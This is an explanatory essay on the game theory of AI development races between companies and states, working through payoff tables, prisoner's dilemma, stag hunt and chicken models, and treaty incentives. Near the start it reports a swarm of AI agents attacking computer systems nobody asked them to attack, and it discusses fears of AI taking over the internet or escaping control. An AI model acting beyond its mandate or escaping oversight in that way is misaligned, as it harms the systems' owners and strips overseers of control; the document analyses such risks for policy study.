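# Why rivals keep building dangerous AI: payoffs and treaty incentives in AI development races

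## The choice between building and holding back

An AI development race is a contest between companies, or between governments, to build the most capable AI systems ("frontier" AI) before their rivals do. Several contestants say the technology could cause a catastrophe but still build it, often arguing that a rival would build it anyway. Researchers study this situation with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They model what each actor gains or loses by racing or holding back, and which agreements between rivals could change that choice.

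Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but he has also warned about the dangers of AI. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) lists loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks. He wrote it after a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage, and he worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI at 10 to 25 per cent, according to NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It Is Still Intensifying* (2026).

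Anthropic keeps building because, Amodei argued, not building either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wants pacing, which means advancing no faster than safety work allows. Umoh (2026) pointed out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the speed limits Amodei proposed in September depend on coordination across the industry, not on Anthropic acting alone. Amodei's one unilateral commitment at that time was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.

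Like him, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued for pacing in the interview that Umoh describes, and suggested that the leading companies were discussing collective action. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that the US set up a standards body to examine new models, and that the companies coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* (2026). All three run companies that are in the race, yet they seem to prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race.

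Rivalry is only part of the explanation. NDTV reports that some developers think the benefits are worth the risk, and that some think nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it. Either motive would lead a developer to build even without rivals. Game theory applies to the third motive, the belief that slowing down would just let someone else build dangerous AI first.

### Companies and governments

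Bharath Reddy, a researcher at the Takshashila Institution in India, writes in *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* (The Indian Express, 2026) that companies and governments each point to their own rivals as a reason not to hold back. A company that delays a release, spends heavily on safety or withholds a powerful capability may hand an advantage to its competitors, and it needs users, developers and a high valuation to pay for the next model. Governments treat AI as an instrument of national power, so they fear that restraint would give rival countries an advantage.

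Anthropic makes a corporate version of the argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. An earlier edition committed the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The current edition drops that commitment, citing a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Anthropic also argued that when reaching a danger threshold triggers costly measures or a pause, a company has a motive not to declare that it has reached one.

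House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing AI rules into law would mean that the US "will lose the race to China", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026). President Trump called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy". His case differs from Amodei's, because someone who sees no danger has no reason to hold back. China's position is closer to Amodei's. Xi Jinping warned in June 2026 of a "loss of control" of the technology, yet Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that his government has rejected calls to slow down, which it regards as an American attempt to secure technological dominance.

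Competition between companies and competition between states affect each other. A government that put the same limit on all its companies would remove much of the domestic problem, since no company would lose ground to a rival at home by obeying, but it would still face foreign competitors. Amodei runs a company, but he cites rival states when he argues that somebody must build. He also notes that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult without government support, so companies may be unable to solve even their own part of the problem alone.

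### Signing and abstaining

Discussions of a pause tend to confuse the decision to sign a restraint agreement with the decision to abstain, which means stopping or slowing frontier development whether or not a treaty requires it. An actor can do either without the other, so it has four possible positions.

A signer who complies with a treaty gives up the prize for being first, which may be profit, market position or strategic power. It may also have to let inspectors in. In return, it faces a smaller chance of catastrophe if enough others also hold back, and it does not fall behind those who do. It worries most about a breakout, in which one actor advances, secretly or openly, while the others abstain. NDTV reports that some in the industry fear someone would secretly break even a mutual agreement.

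**A signer who cheats** wants the others to hold back while it gains an advantage. One scenario in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic situations for testing AI systems, casts the reader as a defence minister negotiating with a rival over autonomous weapons. If both countries sign and enforce a verifiable limit, they keep rough military parity and lower the chance of accidental escalation. If the minister's country accelerates while the rival genuinely limits itself, it gains a decisive edge in the air, which the minister ranks as the best outcome. That edge depends on the rival keeping its word, so a cheat who is discovered risks any penalty in the agreement and a renewed race against a rival that will be slow to trust it again. Cheating also adds to a danger that the cheat shares.

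An outsider that races never signed the agreement, so nobody can accuse it of cheating. It has fewer rivals for the prize, and it benefits from any safety the signers' restraint produces without holding back itself. But it forgoes the benefits reserved for members, and it may face sanctions if the signers have provided for them. The signers may also decide that restraint is pointless while the outsider keeps racing, and start racing again.

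**The outsider who abstains** holds back without a promise from anyone else to do the same. Anthropic now declines to commit in advance to this kind of lone pause. The outsider adds nothing to the danger and remains free to restart, but it gives up the prize, and a catastrophe that a rival causes will still reach it. The others also cannot rely on its restraint, because it could restart at any time.

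Anthropic has tried to find a compromise between these positions by committing to follow its own recommendations for the whole industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

### Payoffs and the two-by-two table

A game-theoretic model gives each actor a payoff for each possible result, a number that represents how good the result is for that actor. The simplest version has two actors, A and B, who each either abstain or race, meaning they develop frontier AI as fast as they can. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

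| | B abstains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | C, C | S, T |
| **A races** | T, S | R, R |

T is the payoff from racing alone, C from mutual restraint, R from a mutual race, and S from abstaining alone. Much of the literature instead uses R (reward) for mutual restraint, which is C here, and P (punishment) for a mutual race, which is R here.

The table does not show whether an actor has signed a treaty. An actor that builds while its rival holds back receives T whether it is breaking a treaty or never signed one, though penalties may make T worth less to a violator. A treaty affects the choice to the extent that it changes these payoffs or what each actor expects the other to do.

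A's best reply to each of B's choices is the one with the higher payoff for A in that column. If B abstains, A compares C with T. If B races, A compares S with R. A choice that gives A the higher payoff in both columns is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for A whatever B does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), safe development corresponds to abstaining and unsafe development to racing. In the notation above, the payoffs in each round are T = 2.4, R = 2, C = 1 and S = 0.6. Since 2.4 is greater than 1 and 2 is greater than 0.6, unsafe development is dominant in every round.

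An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither actor gains by changing its own choice alone. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states and a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. It illustrates equilibrium with two friends choosing between two coffee shops. Each friend prefers a different shop, but both would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because even the friend who prefers the other shop would be worse off going there alone. A game can therefore have more than one equilibrium, and identifying them is not enough to predict which one the players will reach. An equilibrium also need not be anybody's favourite result.

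In the *Falling Behind* experiment, a developer's unsafe choices put only that developer at risk. Before that risk is counted, two developers who always play unsafe can each expect 68 over the whole race, and two who always play safe can each expect 59. Mutual safety gives the better result once the risk from constant unsafe play passes about 13 per cent, because 87 per cent of 68 is roughly 59. Many fears about advanced AI instead concern a catastrophe that would harm every actor, whoever causes it. Roussel and colleagues call this loss a "public cost", and they let it exceed anything a state could gain by winning.

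An invented example shows how the shared risk of catastrophe affects the choice. Suppose A gains 6 if it races alone, 3 if both actors race or both hold back, and nothing if it holds back alone. Each actor who races adds 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. A's payoff is its gain minus the chance of catastrophe multiplied by A's loss if one occurs.

| Result for A | Gain | Shared hazard | Payoff if A's loss is 10 | Payoff if A's loss is 50 |
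|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races alone (T) | 6 | 10% | 5 | 1 |
| Mutual restraint (C) | 3 | 0% | 3 | 3 |
| Mutual race (R) | 3 | 20% | 1 | −7 |
| Abstains alone (S) | 0 | 10% | −1 | −5 |

With a loss of 10, racing is A's dominant strategy. It gives A 5 rather than 3 if B abstains, and 1 rather than −1 if B races. If B reasons the same way, the only equilibrium is a mutual race that leaves each with 1, when both could have had 3 by abstaining. With a loss of 50, abstaining is dominant, giving A 3 rather than 1 if B abstains and −5 rather than −7 if B races. The switch comes at a loss of 30 because racing always gains A an extra 3 but raises the probability of the loss by 10 percentage points, which adds an expected loss of 3.

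### What the numbers stand for

The loss in that example can't be looked up, because a payoff depends on what an actor believes will happen and how much the actor cares about it. People who agree on the arithmetic can still differ on both. Roussel and colleagues note that states in their model act on the cost of losing control as they perceive it, whatever the true cost. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which examines the case for a race to artificial general intelligence, includes a similar table and tells readers to focus on the order of the payoffs rather than the particular numbers. In the order assumed by those who favour racing, racing is the dominant strategy. The paper disputes that order, arguing that racing raises several risks, may bring smaller rewards than its supporters think, and makes opponents more likely to race.

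Anthropic's position fits neither column of the example, but changing one belief produces something close to it. Suppose A expects a rival who races alone to be so careless that the hazard is 25 per cent instead of 10. With a loss of 50, abstaining alone is now worth −12.5 to A, which is worse than the −7 of a mutual race. A should therefore race if B races and abstain if B abstains. If B thinks as poorly of A, there are two equilibria, mutual restraint and a mutual race, much as with the coffee shops. A and B now disagree about the hazard of A racing alone, which A puts at 10 per cent and B at 25, and game theory doesn't require them to agree.

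Dario Amodei holds that a careful company near the front can pull others towards better safety practices. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he considers the trade worthwhile. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He accepts that both effects occur, but he rates Anthropic's own safety standards as badly inadequate, so he thinks the safety the company spreads is too small a benefit to justify the acceleration.

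Values can divide people just as sharply. Karpf (2026), a critic of Amodei's essay, observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. Profit therefore belongs among Anthropic's payoffs, however sincere its chief executive's fears may be. If the gain from racing alone in the example rises from 6 to 10 and the feared loss stays at 50, racing while the rival abstains yields 5, compared with 3 for abstaining too. The best reply to an abstaining rival changes from restraint to racing, even though the fear is the same. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has an odder motive than profit. He wants to be there to see advanced AI even if it proves bad for humanity, according to Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*. A model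 can include that wish as a payoff too, but it would reflect Musk's preferences, not those of the people who share the hazard with him.

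## Which game the AI race resembles

Game theorists classify contests like this one by the order of the four payoffs, T, C, R and S. The order matters because a promise that leads a rival to hold back in one game encourages it to race in another. In an AI race, the order depends on what an actor thinks it would gain by winning, what it would lose if a rival won, and how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be.

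### Building the payoffs

W is an actor's payoff if it wins the race and keeps its AI under control. L is its payoff if the rival wins and keeps control. L is usually negative, since the loser may end up poorer or at the winner's mercy. D is the size of the loss from a catastrophe, which falls on both actors. The chance of a catastrophe is p1 when one actor races and p2 when both do. C, the payoff from mutual restraint, is set to zero because restraint leaves things as they are.

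An actor that races alone is sure to finish first. It loses D with probability p1 and otherwise gains W:

T = (1 − p1)W − p1·D

The rival that abstained faces the same catastrophe. If none occurs, it gets the loser's payoff:

S = (1 − p1)L − p1·D

When both race, each has an even chance of winning, so without a catastrophe each can expect the average of W and L:

R = (1 − p2)(W + L)/2 − p2·D

Suppose, for illustration, that W = 1, L = −1 and D = 9. The winner gains what the loser loses, and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. Changing only the two probabilities produces three different games.

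| p1 | p2 | T | C | R | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 20% | −1.00 | 0 | −1.80 | −2.60 | Stag hunt |
| 5% | 20% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.80 | −1.40 | Chicken |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after two suspects, questioned separately, who each do better by betraying the other, although both would do better if both kept quiet. With a 5 per cent risk, an actor whose rival abstains gets 0.50 by racing and 0 by abstaining. If the rival races, the actor gets −0.45 by racing and −1.40 by abstaining. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy, so both actors race and get −0.45, even though they would each get 0 if both abstained.

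In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and a hunter who doubts the other goes after a rabbit alone. The AI race has the same structure when the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent. The expected loss from catastrophe (0.2 × 9 = 1.8) is then larger than the expected gain from winning alone (0.8), so neither actor wants to race if the other abstains. But if one races, the other does better by racing too (−1.80) than by abstaining (−2.60). Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both equilibria, which is why some authors call this game a trust dilemma.

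An actor should abstain from racing if it is at least 44 per cent confident that its rival will abstain too. Let q be the probability it gives to the rival abstaining. Abstaining is then worth −2.6(1 − q), and racing is worth −q − 1.8(1 − q). The two are equal when q = 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44.

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The AI race resembles Chicken when a second racer makes it much more dangerous, for instance because both actors cut corners. An actor then prefers to race if its rival abstains (a payoff of 0.50 rather than 0) but to abstain if its rival races (−1.40 rather than −1.80). In each of the two equilibria in which the actors make definite choices, one races and the other abstains. The 44 per cent threshold now works the other way, so an actor should race if it is more than 44 per cent confident that its rival will abstain.

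A believable promise to abstain persuades a rival in a stag hunt to abstain too, but encourages a rival in chicken to race. In a prisoner's dilemma it makes no difference, because the rival races either way.

### Where one game turns into another

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at the point where racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint. Setting T equal to C gives (1 − p1)W = p1·D, or

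p1 = W/(W + D)

With W = 1 and D = 9, the switch happens at 10 per cent. L and p2 are not in the formula because it compares an actor's choices only when its rival abstains.

The best reply to a racing rival depends on which of R and S is larger. If the risk is the same with one racer or two, D cancels out of that comparison, and racing is better whenever winning is better than losing. Abstaining becomes the better reply only if a second racer adds enough danger. With p1 at 5 per cent, the game becomes chicken once p2 passes about 15.6 per cent. With p1 at 20 per cent and p2 at 30 per cent, abstaining is dominant, because it is better against an abstaining rival and yields −2.60 rather than −2.70 against a racing one.

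Just above the 10 per cent line, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but an actor would choose it only if it were very confident that its rival would hold back too. When p1 and p2 have the same value p, and L = −W, the confidence it needs is (1 − p)W/(p·D). This is 81 per cent at a risk of 12 per cent, and 26 per cent at a risk of 30 per cent.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that being months behind on advanced AI could mean being behind for good. He concluded that any arms control agreement in a tight race would be unstable, because breaking it would be too easy and tempting. The commentator Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence is the wrong comparison. He said a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but for those who fear AI, building it already amounts to using it, and a state that abstained would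 have nothing to retaliate with. Ash thinks the case for restraint fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, tries to refute both men.

The most explicit model on this side comes from RAND, the American research organisation where Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. It assumes that exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), whatever they choose. That country receives a payoff of W and the other receives L. L is positive because a country can benefit from adopting what another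 has developed.

Two countries that choose the same pace have even odds of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country costs both of them c, which stands for the expected harm from misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers. In the letters used above:

- C = (W + L)/2
- T = (1 − x)W + xL − c
- R = (W + L)/2 − c
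- S = xW + (1 − x)L − c

Subtracting C from T gives the condition for a prisoner's dilemma:

(0.5 − x)(W − L) > c

If c is larger than the left-hand side, both countries holding to the baseline is also an equilibrium, and the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. With the invented values W = 10, L = 2 and x = 0.25, for example, the left-hand side is 2. A shared cost of 1 then gives T = 7, C = 6, R = 5 and S = 3, which is a prisoner's dilemma. A shared cost of 3 gives C = 6, T = 5, R = 3 and S = 1, which is a stag hunt.

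The report's model therefore supports a weaker claim than its title makes. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the condition holds, and the report gives no estimate of c or x. The condition also compares the danger with the part of the prize that speed can win, which is never more than half the gap between winning and losing. If accelerating barely improved a country's odds, leaving the slower country a 45 per cent chance of winning, a shared harm of 0.4 would be enough to stop the example from being a prisoner's dilemma.

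The model is less informative about a moratorium than about pacing because it leaves out the choice to stop. A country that holds back still develops AI at the baseline rate and may still win. The model also assumes that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Under that assumption, Abraham and colleagues dismiss chicken as unrealistic because it would require the slower country to be more likely to win. They acknowledge that the game would change if c were higher when both countries accelerate. If c in the example is 1 when one country accelerates and 4 when both do, the payoffs become T = 7, C = 6, S = 3 and R = 2. This is chicken, even though the faster country is still more likely to win.

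A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China can sabotage each other directly. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

### The case for a trust dilemma

The argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their survival first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts these assumptions but argues that they make racing itself extremely dangerous.

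A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. The leader avoids this only if the rival doesn't understand what is coming, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it can win. But if the rival didn't understand, there would be no reason to race. A project that size is unlikely to stay secret, and a race close enough to give the rival hope would leave no time for safety. Spying doesn't solve the problem either, because a rival that can steal the research keeps pace and one that can't may attack.

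If the state does finish, it may lose control of what it has built, because an AI that could defeat every other army could also defeat its maker. Katzke and Futerman add that such an advantage requires AI capabilities to rise very suddenly, which is when methods of control are most likely to fail. If control holds, the few people who run the system would have the same advantage over their own government, so an American project to defend democracy from Chinese AI might end democracy in the United States.

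Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that states would go to war. They note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that an attack might not destroy a rival's programme, and that nuclear powers are unlikely to fight over activity that looks harmless. They still think a state might risk an attack if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. These doubts weaken the argument about war more than the argument about racing. The first applies to both, though, since leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction have little reason to race for it.

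These dangers lower W and raise p1 and D until T falls below C. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a table in which C = 10, T = 2, R = 1 and S = 0, though the table matches their description only if one reads the column player's payoff first. A state with these payoffs should abstain if it is just 11 per cent confident that its rival will. They infer that verification could be far from perfect, because the confidence a state needs falls as the gap between the payoffs for mutual restraint and a mutual race widens.

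The confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint before abstaining itself depends on how much it would lose by racing when its rival abstains, compared with how much it would lose by abstaining when its rival races. Raising T, the payoff from racing while the rival abstains, from 2 to 9.9 increases the confidence needed to 91 per cent but leaves the gap between the two equilibria unchanged, so the gap alone doesn't determine it.

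Another of their examples shows how demanding the requirement can be. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman predict that a state which puts survival first would build. By the same reasoning, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent confident that China would not build one. The corresponding figure in the paper's other example is 11 per cent, so the two cases would need very different inspections.

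*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* derives the trust dilemma more simply, using the formulas above with p1 = p2 and L = −W. Its author agrees that building nuclear weapons can be a prisoner's dilemma. In the post's example, a bomb costs 1 to build and lets a state that has the only one take 2 from its rival, so racing is dominant. Using the weapons has different payoffs, because a state that strikes an armed rival suffers retaliation. Each state does best to refrain if its rival refrains, but to strike if its rival strikes, since a strike destroys some of the rival's missiles. The author thinks building superintelligence resembles using the weapons, because it could be disastrous for the builder even if the rival does nothing.

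On this model, Ash's threshold of 50 per cent is right only if doom is as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. The author regards nine as conservative, since doom means the complete loss of human control and probably extinction. A reader replied that leaders may weigh the outcomes differently, because superintelligence might spare them from ageing and death. A leader who gives that hope enough weight could value winning about as highly as he fears doom, which would bring his threshold back to about 50 per cent.

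The post also covers people who see little danger. If losing is less bad than winning is good, and the risk is low enough, both sides prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. With W = 1, L = −0.2, D = 9 and a 2 per cent risk, the payoff from a mutual race, R, is about 0.21, compared with 0 for mutual restraint. Two governments with those beliefs face no dilemma and would reject a treaty even if each knew the other would keep it.

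Katja Grace has questioned the word "race" for years, including in a 2023 essay for *Time*. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she writes that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". The effort people put into winning doesn't show that the prize is worth having. Grace acknowledges that her view sounds odd when developers say they are racing and behave accordingly. She compares it to pointing at chess champions in the middle of hard-fought games and denying that there is a tournament.

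### The assumption that separates them

In the RAND, Manhattan Trap and LessWrong models, an actor should race if it is sure that its rival will. The models differ on whether an actor gains by racing when its rival abstains. It does in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust dilemma it loses by racing alone.

That disagreement is about how the loss from a catastrophe compares with the gain from winning. Rearranging the switching formula gives the ratio of loss to gain at which an actor stops wanting to race alone, D/W = (1 − p1)/p1. Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of things going very badly would put this ratio between nine and three. Someone who shares his estimate and considers a catastrophe at least nine times as bad as winning is good should not want to race alone.

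His estimate, however, covers AI as a whole, while p1 is the risk from one particular actor racing alone. If each developer also thinks its rival is more careless than it is, as in the earlier example, the race can become a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two actors puts the risk at 5 per cent if its own system wins and at 20 per cent if the rival's does. With the earlier values of W, L and D, each expects payoffs of T = 0.50, C = 0, R = −1.05 and S = −2.60, so racing is the dominant strategy for both. If both instead put the risk at 20 per cent whoever wins, they would be in a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues leave out this possibility by giving both countries the same beliefs, though they list differing perceptions as a topic for later work.

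Ash is wrong about which game the race resembles, but he has good reason to worry about how it will end. His main fear is that a rival would build in secret and win. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* correctly observes that the payoff from losing, L, can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But a low L can make mutual restraint much harder to achieve. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might revive the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. If losing is as bad as a catastrophe (L = −9) and the risk is 20 per cent, mutual restraint is still an equilibrium, but an actor needs to be 80 per cent confident that its rival will hold back, instead of 44 per cent.

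An actor in a stag hunt should therefore care a great deal about what its rival is doing. Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. They also warn that talk of a race may push China into one. These points would not matter in a prisoner's dilemma, where the United States would race whatever China did, but in a stag hunt a mistaken belief that China is racing could start the race.

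The models also all assume, perhaps wrongly, that a second racer adds no danger. In the LessWrong model, only the winner's AI can cause doom. When a reader raised a game in which any launch is fatal, the author replied that if the loser's AI could cause doom too, abstaining could become the only equilibrium throughout the upper range of risk. The formulas support this. If each racer independently has a chance p1 of causing the catastrophe, with W = 1, L = −1 and D = 9, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when p1 is below 10 per cent and a stag hunt only between 10 and about 11 per cent. Above that, abstaining is dominant, because joining the race adds more danger than a chance of winning is worth. On this assumption, the trust dilemma nearly disappears, and an actor that fears AI enough to want mutual restraint has almost enough reason to abstain alone.

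### When one state is ahead

All these models give two actors that make the same choice the same chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues let one state lead, which produces an outcome that none of the others contains. Each state either races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if that state wins, or pauses, which carries none. Four variables decide what it does:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is zero when the states are level.
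- The winner's advantage, g, is the difference between winning and losing safely (W − L). Winning is worth 1, so at g = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at g = 0 losing safely is as good as winning.
- D is again the loss from a catastrophe, here uncontrolled superintelligence.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably the more capable state wins.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). This probability is 50 per cent when the states are level and 88 per cent when Δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ, which is a factor of about 4.5 when σ = 0.1.

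Comparing the expected payoffs gives two thresholds for each state. Let F be the chance that the other state would win if both made the same choice. A state pauses in response to a pause if

D ≥ (g/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))·F − 1

and it pauses in response to a race if

D ≥ (0.85g/0.15)(e^B − 1)·F − 1

F is small for the leader and large for the follower, so the leader will pause for a smaller loss than the follower will. The thresholds below are for g = 1 and σ = 0.1.

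| | Pauses if the other pauses | Pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Either state, when level | D of 1.6 or more | D of 8.9 or more |
| Leader, Δ = 0.2 | Any D | D of 1.4 or more |
| Follower, Δ = 0.2 | D of 3.6 or more | D of 16.4 or more |

Roussel and colleagues name four outcomes, three of which apply when the two states are level. In Preemption, where D is below 1.6, both states race. In Trust, where D is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state does whatever it expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, where D is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

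The remaining outcome, Subversion, occurs only when one side has a clear lead. At Δ = 0.2 and D = 2, the leader pauses and the follower races. Pausing cuts the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 62 per cent but makes any win safe, so its expected payoff is 0.51, compared with 0.45 if it raced. Racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent and its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21. Only a win by the follower can cause a catastrophe, so the chance of one is about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both raced.

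Subversion resembles chicken, except that in chicken either actor could be the one that races, and here it is the follower. The leader has the most to lose from an accident and a good chance of winning even if it moves slowly, while the follower is unlikely to win unless it cuts corners. A treaty that reassured the follower about the leader's intentions would not change this, because the follower already expects the leader to pause and races for that reason. The follower would pause only if it feared a larger loss or the prize were smaller. At this gap, both states pause once D reaches 3.6.

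The thresholds also depend on the prize and the uncertainty, σ. For two evenly matched states, cutting the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the loss needed for a stable mutual pause from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling σ has almost the same effect, because speed then matters less to who wins. In Roussel and colleagues' equations, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures uncertainty about which one, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

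### How far the assumptions carry the result

Because someone always wins in this model, the states still finish the race after a mutual pause, only safely, and a leader with an 88 per cent chance of winning keeps that chance. That is why the leader at Δ = 0.2 will match a pause however small D is. Under a lasting ban, nobody would build superintelligence, so nobody would win. If a state that breaks the ban is certain to win, and a world without superintelligence is worth 0.5 to each state, halfway between winning and losing, then a state keeps the ban only if D is at least 2.3. For level states, that threshold is up moderately from 1.6, but it gives the leader a new reason to refuse. The model supports careful development better than it supports the moratorium in the paper's title.

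A pause probably wouldn't remove all the risk either. If a state that paused and won still had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and racing gave the same speed advantage as before, level states would need a D of 2.7 instead of 1.6. Rendall and colleagues point to a longer-term problem with restrictions: better algorithms may eventually let many actors build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

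The 15 per cent risk from racing is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys. In these, the median forecast for human extinction is often around 5 per cent, and between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes that bad. They acknowledge that such surveys are very uncertain. The survey figures also describe the danger of advanced AI in general, while the model requires an estimate of the extra danger from racing instead of pausing.

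The same 15 per cent fixes the speed advantage, because the model treats safety as a tax on progress. Changing it therefore moves the two thresholds in opposite directions. For level states with g = 1 and σ = 0.1:

| Risk from racing | Pauses if the other pauses | Pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | D of 2.9 or more | D of 5.2 or more |
| 15% | D of 1.6 or more | D of 8.9 or more |
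| 30% | D of 0.6 or more | D of 21.3 or more |

A more dangerous race makes mutual restraint easier to sustain, but it also makes a lone pause harder to justify, because the rival who keeps racing is much faster. In reality, greater danger and greater speed need not go together. If a race with a 5 per cent risk were as fast as the one with a 15 per cent risk, the threshold for matching a pause would be 6.8 rather than 2.9.

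Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived loss is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. They also cite the governments that set up AI safety institutes after the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. This shows that more people take the danger seriously, but not that any government thinks the loss outweighs the prize. Some later evidence points the other way, as Rendall and colleagues report that a round of dismissals in early 2025 targeted most of the federal employees working on AI, including AI safety. Two of the moratorium paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter and wants superintelligence prohibited until scientists agree that it can be built safely. They and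 their co-authors nevertheless concede that competition still dominates.

The restriction to two states may matter most. Roussel and colleagues defend it on the grounds that few countries have the computing power and talent for superintelligence, and they expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes could not compete at the frontier today, but one serious competitor is enough to spoil an agreement. In the stag hunt with a 20 per cent risk, an actor needed to be 44 per cent confident that its one rival would not race. With five rivals who decide independently, it needs to be 85 per cent confident in each, assuming a single racer does as much harm as the lone rival did. Rivals also differ in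 how dangerous they think AI is, and those who fear it least are the most likely to race.

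## How a private prize and a shared danger produce speed

A developer decides how much computing power to put into its next model, how long to test it and which precautions to skip. It rarely has to choose between racing at full speed and stopping. Game-theoretic models of these decisions therefore replace the two-by-two table with a continuous scale and predict which point on it each actor will choose.

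Suppose three labs would each be worth $1 trillion in a future without a catastrophe. Any of them can finish a month sooner by testing less, which adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that ruins all three. That extra risk costs each lab $10 billion on average. If finishing sooner brings a lab $15 billion of business, it gains $5 billion overall, so it hurries. But it takes that business from its rivals, so the industry as a whole loses $30 billion. If all three hurry, none finishes before the others, and each is $30 billion worse off than if all had kept testing.

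Economists call harm that falls on others an externality. The hurried lab keeps the whole gain from its speed but bears only a third of the danger it adds to the industry. Everyone outside the industry faces the danger too, but the labs leave them out of their calculations.

### Giving up safety to win

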